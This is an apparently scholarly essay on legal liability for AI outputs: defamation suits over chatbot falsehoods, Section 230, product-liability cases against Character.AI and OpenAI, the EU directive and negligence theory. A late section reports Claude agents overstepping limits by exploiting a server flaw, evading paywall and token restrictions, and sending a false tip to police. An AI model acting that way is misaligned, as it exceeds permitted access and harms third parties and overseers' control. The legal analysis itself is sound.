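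One of the clearest recent rulings is *Bouck v. Meta*. Scammers used advertisements on Facebook and Instagram to persuade people to buy Chinese penny stocks, and victims sued the sites' owner, Meta, alleging that its advertising tools had used AI to write some of the false statements. In March 2026 the judge reasoned that if Meta was sufficiently involved in creating the advertisements, they came from Meta as well as from the scammers (Tushnet 2026, *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*). He accepted that the tool wouldn't have produced the words without the scammers' inspiration, but he called those words "still the creation of Meta" (Goldman 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). On the same day he ruled for Meta in *Suddeth*, where the plaintiffs complained only that its algorithms had spread the scammers' own advertisements.

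The judge's reasoning may be too simple for some advertisements. If a scammer asked for a promise of enormous weekly returns and the tool only reworded it, the lie came from the scammer. But if the tool added a false story about a customer who had grown rich, Meta contributed a lie of its own. The same distinction applies when a user asks a chatbot to write a post accusing a neighbor of theft and the chatbot makes up a witness.

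In June the judge still dismissed the suit by Bouck and the other plaintiffs, because a federal statute bars such state-law claims about false statements that lead people to buy securities. Their argument that Meta had helped write the false statements got them past Section 230, but it also brought their claims under that statute.

In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), the Ninth Circuit held that Meta couldn't immediately appeal rulings that denied it Section 230 protection. Even a company that Section 230 protects may therefore have to go through a whole trial before an appeals court considers an early ruling against it. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) criticizes the decision because much of the section's value was in avoiding the cost of a lawsuit.

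AI companies seem reluctant to rely on Section 230. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner observes that it hasn't played a central role in the few individual injury suits against them so far.

Section 230 might protect the user while leaving the provider exposed. It covers users of online services as well as providers, and Volokh notes that it protects a person who copies text from the internet into a blog. Suppose someone asks a chatbot an innocent question about a colleague, is falsely told that the colleague has a criminal conviction, and posts the answer. If the chatbot's company created the information, the user may be able to argue that it came from "another" content provider. A user who asked for the accusation would have a much weaker case, and anyone who posts an accusation knowing it is false is to blame regardless of the statute.

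### False accusations in court

The first major American ruling on a libel claim over a chatbot's output came in May 2025, when a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued the company after a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely reported that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes things up, and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

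Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* sets out the grounds for the ruling. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as a statement of fact. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was careless, or that it knew or suspected the accusation was false, and he admitted that he had suffered no actual damage. Any one of these would have seriously weakened his case, so the ruling gives limited guidance about a plaintiff whose readers believe the chatbot.

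The court's reliance on warnings is the most doubtful part of the ruling. As Volokh points out, a newspaper that prints that John Smith is a child molester can't escape liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate. Someone who passes on a rumor is also liable, even though everyone knows rumors are often false. AI companies also advertise their models as reliable. A general warning appears with true and false answers alike, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart. *Walters* is easier to defend as a ruling about one reader who knew not to trust the output.

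Wolf River Electric, a solar panel company in Minnesota, says its customers did believe a false AI output. It alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), one customer canceled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive told them the report was false. Google's summary cited sources, but the company says none of them contained the claim. It estimates its damages at $110 million to $210 million.

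Google moved the case to federal court 87 days after receiving a letter that put Wolf River's losses at $24.7 million. The limit was 30 days, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts. Nobody has reported a ruling on the merits since. Wolf River seems to have a much stronger case than Walters did, because the company has evidence of lost business and is apparently not a public figure.

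The activist Robby Starbuck has got further against Google. He complains of 22 outputs from Google's AI products between August and October 2025, which included claims that he had a criminal record, had shot a man in the leg, and had abused an ex-wife who doesn't exist. He had complained publicly about earlier falsehoods in 2023 and 2024, and Google's legal department received written notices from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 outputs came two days after the second notice.

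On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the defamation suit *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). She declined to follow *Walters*, which was decided after both sides had gathered evidence, and said she couldn't tell which warnings Google had shown to whom. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that readers believed the statement. Google had assumed, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, and it didn't include Section 230 among its three arguments for dismissal. The case can now proceed to the exchange of evidence.

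Part of Starbuck's complaint relies on text the AI generated about itself. This text allegedly stated that the AI had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams accepted that this might be true because, at this stage, a claim in Delaware only has to be possible. But a model that made up an ex-wife could also have made up the user count, and a model usually has no access to records of its own design. Google's logs and its engineers' testimony would be much better evidence.

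A German court has gone further than any of these. On 28 May 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for false claims that AI Overviews made about two companies, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. The overview described an alleged fraud scheme under its own headings, in a structure that PPC Land reports didn't appear in any single source. A similar answer appeared after the companies sent Google a formal warning. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Richard Connor of Deutsche Welle, the judges replied that the overview was "a self-contained statement" and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable. Google said it would appeal.

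Newer American suits involve subtler errors. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the plaintiffs claim that AI summaries of real documents overstate the accusations in them, which is also a common complaint against newspapers. If a summary turns an allegation into a finding of guilt, the source isn't responsible for the difference.

### A state of mind for a sentence nobody wrote

American libel law depends heavily on what the publisher knew. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials, and later other public figures, have had to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private individuals usually need to prove only negligence.

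*Sullivan* concerned an advertisement with errors that the newspaper could have found by checking its own files. The Supreme Court held that the files didn't prove knowledge, because the people responsible for publishing the advertisement had to have known about the errors themselves. The same reasoning suggests that an AI company didn't "know" the truth merely because it was somewhere in the training data, since nobody at the company had it in mind or had seen the false sentence.

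Volokh argues that a company knows its software is spreading a particular falsehood once the victim has reported it and the company doesn't take reasonable steps to stop the model from repeating it. In the *Starbuck* case, Adams thought it possible that Google's legal department included people responsible for the outputs, or had passed Starbuck's notices to them. If Google shows that the notices were about different falsehoods, or that its engineers tried to fix the problem, Starbuck will find it much harder to prove actual malice.

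A calculation shows why complaints matter so much. Suppose a model invents a criminal record in 0.5% of its answers about a certain person. If the company asks about that person 1,000 times, and the answers are independent, the chance of finding the error is

1 − 0.995^1,000 ≈ 99.3%.

To do this for 8 billion people, it would need 8 trillion questions. It can't reasonably check everyone in advance, but after a complaint it has only one person to check.

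The court in *Zeran* worried that services would delete anything that drew a complaint, and a swindler could complain about a true report of his conviction. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Jonathan Turley, a law professor it had once falsely linked to a sexual harassment allegation. The block protects Turley, but it also prevents true statements about him and about anyone else with the same name. Blocking only the invented accusation, however, doesn't suppress anyone's speech, whereas AOL would have been deleting something a person wanted to say. A provider can also ask the complainant for evidence and check whether any source supports the disputed statement.

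Negligence suits the technology better than actual malice because it doesn't require anyone to have known about the sentence. The Georgia court was right that knowing a model makes mistakes doesn't make releasing it negligent, since by that standard every newspaper would be negligent too. A plaintiff has to identify a precaution the company should have taken. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies* suggests software that checks whether a supposed quotation exists and blocks it if it doesn't. Goldman warns that judging companies by industry practice could favor OpenAI, which is big enough to set that practice.

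Courts may also have to decide what a company knows when software reviews its content. In *Bouck*, Meta said that it had reviewed the advertisements automatically, so no person had seen how suspicious they looked. The judge called this response "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use software. Goldman thinks the judge should have considered more carefully when a machine's detection counts as knowledge. He seems right about knowledge in the strict sense, but a company that replaces its editors with software is still responsible for choosing adequate software.

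### When the provider's own account posts the answer

When someone questions a chatbot privately, only that person reads the answer, and they decide whether to share it. On X, people can instead question Grok's account in public, and the account posts a reply that everyone in the conversation can read. The company has then published the words under its product's name, without the user deciding whether to share them.

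Villanueva distinguishes Grok's answers from ordinary hosting. If someone makes a fake war video elsewhere and uploads it to X, X has a strong claim to Section 230 protection. If another user, perhaps only trying to avoid being fooled, asks Grok whether the video is real and Grok wrongly answers yes, that answer is new information from the platform's own system.

The company can't excuse itself by saying the account works automatically. A newspaper that printed every letter without reading it would still be publishing the letters. Users share the blame if they sought the harmful content. Many of the people who asked Grok's account to undress women in January 2026 wanted those pictures and knew they would appear in public. But the company had decided that its account would post such answers, when it could have shown them only to the user or held them for review.

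### A mushroom guide and an airport chart

Words can also injure readers who trust them. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, claiming that the book's descriptions of deadly species were wrong. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them, holding that strict product liability covers physical objects and not the ideas in a book, and that a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its authors are right. It left open the possibility of liability for deliberate misrepresentation.

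The publisher in *Winter* hadn't written or edited the guide. An AI provider lacks this excuse, one of the publisher's best, because it can't say that an independent author wrote its chatbot's advice about mushrooms. The court's other concern, that liability would discourage people from sharing ideas, applies to chatbots to some extent, because a provider might respond by making its chatbot refuse all questions about wild food.

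The injured readers had compared the book to an aeronautical chart, and courts had treated charts as products. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a plane crashed on its approach to Las Vegas, killing all 29 people aboard. The Jeppesen company's chart showed the approach from above and from the side in drawings of the same size, but one covered 15 miles and the other three. The numbers were correct, but the drawings could mislead a pilot who glanced at them. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), Jeppesen was liable for a chart based on a faulty landing procedure, even though the government had designed the procedure and Jeppesen had reproduced it accurately.

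The *Winter* court compared a chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book on how to use one. It added that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product. The difference seems to be that a pilot acts on a chart directly, with little chance to question it, whereas a reader can weigh a book against other sources. That is a doubtful description of the two people who relied on the mushroom guide, but it is a workable test for chatbots. A drug dose that a hospital's system calculates from a patient's weight resembles a chart, while an essay on whether doctors prescribe too many drugs resembles a book, even if the same model wrote both.

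If courts accept this comparison, calling an output a tool will make the supplier *more* responsible. In the pen argument, the word "tool" excuses the company because a pen adds no content. But Jeppesen's charts were tools that pilots used for their content, and *Brocklesby* suggests that a provider might be liable even for an error its model learned from somebody else.

### Instructions for murder

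Accurate words can be dangerous too. In 1993 James Perry killed a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The boy's father had hired Perry to commit the murders so that he could inherit the boy's money. Perry had bought the book *Hit Man* from Paladin Press and followed many of its instructions. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment didn't bar the suit. Paladin had made the unusual concession, for the sake of argument, that it knew and intended that criminals would use the book to plan murders. The court distinguished detailed help with a crime from arguing in the abstract that crime is justified. It also thought a jury could infer the intent from the book itself, which had few obvious lawful uses. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book.

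An AI company is unlikely to admit any such intention. Its model answers questions on every subject, and training it to refuse violent requests is evidence that the company doesn't want murderers as customers. Volokh considers it a difficult and unresolved question whether the law can punish merely knowing or careless distribution of accurate information that helps criminals. He thinks liability for carelessness is unlikely, given how courts have treated other publishers.

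But a book has the same text for every reader, and Paladin couldn't know which buyers were novelists. If a user tells a chatbot whom he wants to kill and it improves his plan, the answer is advice to one person about one crime. American law generally doesn't protect such advice when a person knowingly gives it. But there may be no employee at the chatbot's provider who knew about the user's plan, so the answer could be unprotected without making the company an accomplice.

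### Whose speech is it?

A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so if its outputs are protected speech, the right must belong to someone else. Volokh first considers the company, where people choose the training data and adjust the model to favor some answers over others, much as a newspaper's owners set its editorial policy. Critics doubt that this makes the outputs the company's own message. The law professor Peter Salib argues that companies build these models to produce almost any statement, and Dan Burk, another law professor, compares their outputs to patterns in clouds, which people find meaningful although nobody intended a meaning. In a 2024 case about social media, four Supreme Court justices wondered whether decisions that a company leaves to AI express a human choice. In 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida judge declined to accept that a chatbot's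 outputs are speech.

Volokh thinks the rights of listeners are a stronger basis for protecting AI output. Americans have a right to read foreign propaganda and the works of Aristotle, even though foreign governments and dead philosophers have no rights under the U.S. Constitution. A law against chatbot answers that criticize the government would deprive readers of arguments whether or not anyone "spoke" them. Users also have a right to speak, and Volokh compares a model that helps them write to a camera or voice recorder.

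A company that claims a newspaper's right to speak through its model can hardly deny a newspaper's liability when the model libels someone. If it relies on its users' right to speak instead, it can keep calling itself a toolmaker, but it can't claim that a user wanted to accuse someone of a criminal conviction the model made up. An argument from listeners' rights avoids both problems because it doesn't require a speaker, but it gives little support for protecting false accusations, which readers have no interest in believing. Under all three arguments, the ordinary exceptions to free-speech protection, including libel, still apply.

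xAI has chosen its users' rights in its challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudification services. It says that the law would significantly abridge the First Amendment rights of people who use Grok, according to MPR News (2026), and that it already prohibits nude deepfakes of people who haven't consented. The law makes exceptions where technical or artistic skill is necessary, so it distinguishes, rather roughly, between a picture that takes a person's skill to make and one that anybody can get by asking.

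Judge Frank refused to block the law in September after finding that xAI hadn't shown it would suffer immediate and irreparable harm, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). He didn't decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. xAI had waited almost three months after the law's enactment to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Volokh thinks that pornographic images of people who haven't consented may well have no constitutional protection. If he is right, xAI's best argument will concern the lawful pictures that the ban also prevents its users from making.

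## Defective products and acting agents: when the fault lies in the tool

Courts held Jeppesen liable for its airport charts because the charts were defective. The same rule applies to makers of simpler tools. If the head flies off a new hammer and blinds a carpenter, the manufacturer can't defend itself by saying that a hammer is only a tool. So calling a generative model a tool is not by itself a reason to excuse the company that made it. The pen argument seems to work because pens are rarely defective, and a pen used to write a libel has worked as intended.

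### What makes a product defective

A hammer with a cracked head has a manufacturing defect if the rest of the batch is sound. Models rarely have this kind of defect, since every copy has the same weights. A design defect affects every item the company sells, and American courts use two main tests for it. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits and the cost of a safer alternative. California lets injured people use either test. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the maker has had to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury.

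A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn customers of a danger they wouldn't otherwise notice. The warning has to cover the specific danger. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes gives users a reason to check its facts, but it doesn't warn them that months of conversation might deepen a delusion. A warning also doesn't excuse the maker for a danger it could reasonably have removed.

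Makers also have to allow for foreseeable misuse. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a driver said that a collision had thrust his car's steering column into his head. General Motors argued that it had no duty to make a car safe to crash in, because nobody buys a car for that purpose. A federal appeals court rejected this argument because crashes are foreseeable, even though cars aren't made for crashing. A maker can still escape liability for a bizarre use, but it can't assume that all its customers are careful and sensible.

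### Character.AI as a product

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he came to depend on a chatbot that played a queen from *Game of Thrones* and said it loved him. He withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. His therapist didn't know about the app and suspected social media. In February 2024 he killed himself moments after a last exchange with the chatbot. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google.

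In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the company said that it provided a service, not a product. The federal judge in Florida noted that courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products, and that suits over video games that allegedly inspired violence have failed for this reason. But she also cited a case against the ride-hailing company Lyft, in which a man hit by a Lyft driver said the driver's app was distracting. The court in that case treated the app as a product because the complaint was about its design, not any idea in it.

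Garcia's complaint was also partly about design. The app didn't confirm its users' ages or let them exclude indecent content. Its characters stuttered, displayed the dots that show a person is typing, and often insisted they were real people. The judge held that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

This line is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to a chatbot's tendency to act like a jealous lover, which results from training but also consists entirely of words. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. If courts took that literally, every complaint about a chatbot's words would become a complaint about its design, since a chatbot can produce only what its design allows. A more workable test might be whether the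 company could have changed the feature while leaving adults free to discuss the same subjects. An age check would pass this test, as would a rule that a character must admit to being a program.

In her ruling on speech, the judge accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but it still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. The company compared the chatbot to characters in video games and to people on social media, both of which the First Amendment protects. She answered that the decision depends on *how* Character.AI resembles these things, not on whether it does. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and the player's interaction with a virtual world, and the company hadn't explained why words "strung together by an LLM" do the same.

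The free speech organization FIRE calls the judge's analysis in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* cursory. It has a point, because a conversation with an imaginary queen has dialogue and something of a plot. But the judge said only that she wasn't ready to call the output speech at that stage, so the company could have raised the argument again with more evidence.

She also let Garcia pursue Google for aiding and abetting. Google had allegedly tailored its computing services to Character Technologies' needs, whereas Twitter had offered ISIS the same service as everyone else.

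The companies agreed to settle the case and four similar ones in January 2026 (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*). No jury decided whether the app was defective.

### OpenAI's misuse defense

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it didn't perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. They also accuse the company of negligence.

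In its answer, OpenAI said that Adam had misused ChatGPT. Its usage policies prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. OpenAI added that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

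The usage policies are weak evidence that misuse was unforeseeable, since a company usually bans what it expects people to do. General Motors wouldn't have won its case by telling drivers in the owner's manual not to crash. Terms of use may settle what a customer has promised, but a designer still has to consider what will happen when customers break that promise. A usage policy is especially unlikely to deter a suicidal teenager.

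OpenAI would have a better argument if it could show that a user worked hard to defeat safeguards that protect nearly everyone else. The jury would then need to know how hard those safeguards were to defeat. If a user can get past one just by saying that the question is for a story, the maker should expect many users to do so. The 100 or more recommendations to seek help could support either side, as could ChatGPT's refusals in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

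OpenAI may also argue that Adam's own act broke the chain of causation. But Hart and Honoré's principle applies only to free and informed acts, and it is doubtful that a suicidal 16-year-old's decision qualifies. The judge in *Garcia* didn't accept the defendants' argument that they owed Sewell no duty of care.

In February 2026 a judge coordinated Adam's case with 11 others and paused them all, although the Raines objected, according to the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs who asked for coordination blame particular features of ChatGPT. They say it stored intimate details about its users, displayed humanlike empathy, flattered them, kept prompting them to continue and was available at any hour, so that it could take the place of other people in their lives.

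By August the court had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Four more private suits filed in October will probably join the proceeding, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Nobody has reported a ruling on whether ChatGPT is defective.

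According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), these suits face a difficulty because nobody can trace a model's output to a specific piece of programming. An engineer can point to the bolt that failed in a hammer drill, but not to the weights that produced one bad sentence. The plaintiffs partly avoid this problem by challenging features that OpenAI can change. OpenAI can switch off a chatbot's memory or make it less flattering, and an expert can run the same conversations through both versions many times and count the dangerous replies. If the safer version costs little and gives far fewer dangerous replies, the risk-utility test doesn't require anyone to explain how the model produced a particular sentence.

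### Software in the new European directive

American courts still disagree about whether software is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. Its Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 product liability law, defines software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. This includes AI systems, according to the directive's introductory text. Member states must apply the new rules to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules will still cover earlier ones.

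Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person need only prove a defect, some damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts consider how the company presents the product, its foreseeable uses, and what effect its ability to learn may have. If the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, the court presumes it is defective. The court may also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

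The directive treats hosted and open-weight models differently, though it doesn't use those terms. A manufacturer is normally responsible for defects that existed when the product left its control. The provider of a hosted model keeps control, so it is also responsible for a defective update or for failing to supply a safety update. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This could protect some makers of open-weight models, but a company that builds one into its own product is liable for defects in that product.

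Under the directive, a third party's role in causing the damage also doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, although a court may reduce it if the injured person was at fault. In Europe, OpenAI could therefore still make a version of its argument about Adam Raine, but if a user attacked someone else, it couldn't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the user.

The directive doesn't apply to many harmful outputs because it covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, bodily injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data. If a chatbot falsely calls a man a fraudster, he can't use the directive to recover for his lost reputation. The woman in a fake nude could use it only if she suffered medically recognized psychological harm.

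The EU's new product liability directive may not even cover bad advice that causes an injury. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered a case against an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The court held, under the old law, that wrong advice in a newspaper doesn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive keeps the rule that information isn't a product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the software would be a product and the advice would be information, and courts would have to decide which of them caused the injury.

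### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan argues that American courts should rely mainly on negligence for harm caused by foundation models, the large general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. Negligence covers careless conduct of any kind, while products liability usually requires a product that someone has sold or distributed commercially. Products liability may therefore not apply if a model causes damage while its maker is using it internally, if thieves steal the weights, or if the maker gives the weights away. It also focuses especially on customers, although many people a model might hurt have never used it.

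His argument about misuse concerns benefits that the developer doesn't receive. Suppose that a model can find weaknesses in software, which helps both the companies that repair them and the criminals who exploit them. The developer earns $10 million from this ability, other people gain $50 million from safer software, and criminals do $30 million of damage that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. These figures are invented. Society as a whole gains

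10 + 50 − 30 = $30 million.

If the developer were strictly liable for the misuse, its own result would be

10 − 30 = −$20 million.

The developer would then remove the ability, and everyone would lose the safer software. Under a negligence rule, the developer can offer the ability without paying for the damage, as long as it takes reasonable care. It would still be liable for carelessly giving such a model to a known criminal, even if the model had no defect.

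The argument leaves the victims with a $30 million loss, which seems unfair, since the benefit goes mostly to other people. Ramakrishnan says he is concerned mainly with preventing harm and preserving benefits, and less with justice between the two parties. For anyone who cares more about the victims, the example supports a public compensation fund at least as well as it supports a negligence rule.

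He wants courts to repair a weakness in negligence law, which seldom covers purely financial or emotional harm. A customer defrauded by a company's AI sales agent, for example, might have no claim. Under his proposal, developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

The other weakness is that carelessness is hard to prove. Suppose a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, or agrees with a psychotic man, who then kills his mother, that she is plotting to kill him. The family doesn't know how the company trained or tested the model, and it would be expensive to find out. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. Courts already allow this in some ordinary accidents, such as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passerby. A stronger version of his proposal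 would require the company to prove that it was careful.

This rule would make negligence quite similar to products liability in the worst cases, but a jury could still accept the company's evidence that it had taken every reasonable precaution. The rule also depends on being able to recognize a malfunction. A chatbot that encourages a child's suicide has clearly malfunctioned, but one that correctly answers a secret poisoner's chemistry question has worked as it should. So the rule applies best to outputs that no reasonable user or company would want, and is of little use against most deliberate misuse.

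Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, because their findings could become evidence against them. He concludes that legislatures need to set rules in advance and have independent experts check that developers follow them.

### When nobody wanted the result

The Getty watermarks were outputs that neither the user nor the company wanted. Models that work as agents, carrying out a series of steps on a computer, can also take actions that nobody wanted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites.

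In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, an October article in Fortune, reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. The tip had been marked as spam, so it seems to have done little damage.

The pen argument doesn't work here because there was no outside customer to blame. Anthropic had made the model, and was both running and using it. Products liability might not apply either, since Anthropic hadn't sold anything to anyone.

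In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would create a "responsibility gap". He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behavior. The maker of an ordinary machine meets this condition by deciding how the machine works. But a machine that learns from experience follows rules that nobody wrote, and these may change as it keeps learning. Its maker can't predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to blame either the maker or the operator. Matthias concluded that society has to either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

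His argument requires people to foresee the particular act. Nobody at Anthropic could have predicted that Claude would write to the Philadelphia police about a murder. But unauthorized acts, like misuse by strangers, can be predictable in general even if no single one is. Suppose that tests show an agent doing something unauthorized once in every 10,000 tasks. If customers give it 5 million tasks a day, the company should expect

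5,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 500 unauthorized acts a day.

A company that has this information when it releases the agent is responsible for the decision to release it, even if every one of the 500 is a surprise. If the company hasn't run the tests, we can ask why not.

People also control whether a model can reach the live internet, whether it needs permission before submitting a form, and how soon someone checks what it has done. After these incidents, Anthropic stopped giving its models live internet access in internal evaluations. Like xAI's changes to Grok, this shows that the company had control all along, so the case isn't one of Matthias's gaps.

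Some harm may still be nobody's fault. If a company tests an agent thoroughly and limits what it can reach, and the agent then fails in a way no expert had thought possible, blaming the company would be unfair. We already accept this about some accidents with bridges and medicines. The company may be liable for compensation even when it is not to blame. It earns money from the agent, and the person it hurt may get nothing from it, so it seems fair for the company to bear the loss.

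### The model as an employee

Employers can be responsible for acts they didn't choose. If a delivery driver runs over a cyclist on the way to a customer, the driver's employer has to compensate the cyclist, even if it hired and trained the driver carefully. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It suggests that an AI agent could also be compared to an employee, since both do a job on someone else's behalf.

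Ayres and Balkin (2024) develop this idea in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They don't think AI programs have intentions the way people do, and they see a danger in that. A person who deliberately lies to the police may be committing a crime, but if a program sends the lie, a law that requires intent may apply to nobody. They propose objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would do, whatever the defendant was thinking. A court would then ask whether a reasonable company would have let Claude submit forms to real police departments without a check, rather than what Claude meant by the false tip.

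They add that people shouldn't be able to get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". A bank that replaces its financial advisers with software should owe its customers as much care as before. Otherwise, courts would expect less of the software than of a person, and that alone would give companies a reason to automate the job.

The law requires intent for some wrongs to protect human freedom. If people could be liable for every innocent mistake about a politician, they might be afraid to criticize politicians at all. Ayres and Balkin say this reason doesn't apply to AI programs, which have no freedom to protect and can't be intimidated. That is true, but the companies that provide the programs can be intimidated. A provider that faces liability for careless statements about politicians may train its model to avoid the subject, and users would then lose accurate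 criticism. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't excuse a knowing libel just because an audience wants to hear it. This reply works for deliberate lies but doesn't address honest mistakes, for which the stricter standard would add liability.

The comparison with employees also has limits. The cyclist can sue a careless driver, and others can blame the driver, but a model has no money to pay damages and wouldn't suffer from blame. Vicarious liability also requires the employee to have done something wrong, and it isn't clear what counts as carelessness in a model that does some things better than any person and fails at others that a child could do. Ramakrishnan sees serious difficulties in applying the doctrine to foundation models. Employers usually escape liability for what an employee does on a private errand, but a company could hardly use that defense for a model, which has no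 private life.

It can also be unclear who the employer is. If a man tells an agent to book him a flight and it buys a ticket to the wrong Portland, he looks like the employer to the airline. A Connecticut statute that Ayres and Balkin cite allows electronic agents to form a contract even if nobody reviewed its terms. To the man, the provider has supplied a bad assistant. Both descriptions can be right, since he may have to pay the airline but may then have a claim against the provider.

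In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected what it understood to be the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, and he brought the claim when the airline refused to pay. The tribunal called the airline's argument a remarkable submission, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars.

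California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the Philadelphia tip had led the police to an innocent man and he had sued in California, Anthropic couldn't have argued in its defense that Claude acted on its own.

AB 316 prevents a defendant from blaming the AI system itself, but it doesn't make the defendant automatically liable. The defendant can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, that its system didn't cause the harm, or that someone else was at fault. The pen argument, which blames the human user, therefore remains available.

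### A tool in court and an agent in the shop

Companies now advertise their models as agents that can finish a job without supervision. OpenAI, for example, began rolling out a system of autonomous agents in ChatGPT in October 2026. Suppose a company sells such an agent, promising that customers can leave it to work overnight. The agent deletes a stranger's files, and the company tells the court that its model is only a tool under the customer's control.

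Calling a program both a tool and an agent isn't contradictory. In software, an agent is a program that takes many steps toward a goal without asking for instructions at each one. Such a program can still be a tool in the sense that it can't deserve blame. If a company means only this, its two descriptions support the stranger's case, because they imply that somebody has to answer for what the agent does and that the agent can't.

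The company contradicts itself when it sells the agent as needing no supervision and then blames the customer for not supervising it. A customer who trusted that promise and gave an innocent instruction has a good excuse, because the company persuaded him to give up the supervision that would have made him responsible. The company should have replaced that supervision with safeguards of its own. A customer who told the agent to delete the stranger's files has no such excuse, whatever the advertisement promised.

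If a party wins a case by taking one position, American courts can prevent it from taking the opposite position in a later case. This rule doesn't normally apply to advertisements, so the company could probably make its argument. But a plaintiff could still use the advertisement against it, because advertising helps determine what an ordinary customer expects, and so whether the product is defective under the consumer-expectations test. How a company presents its product also matters under the European directive.

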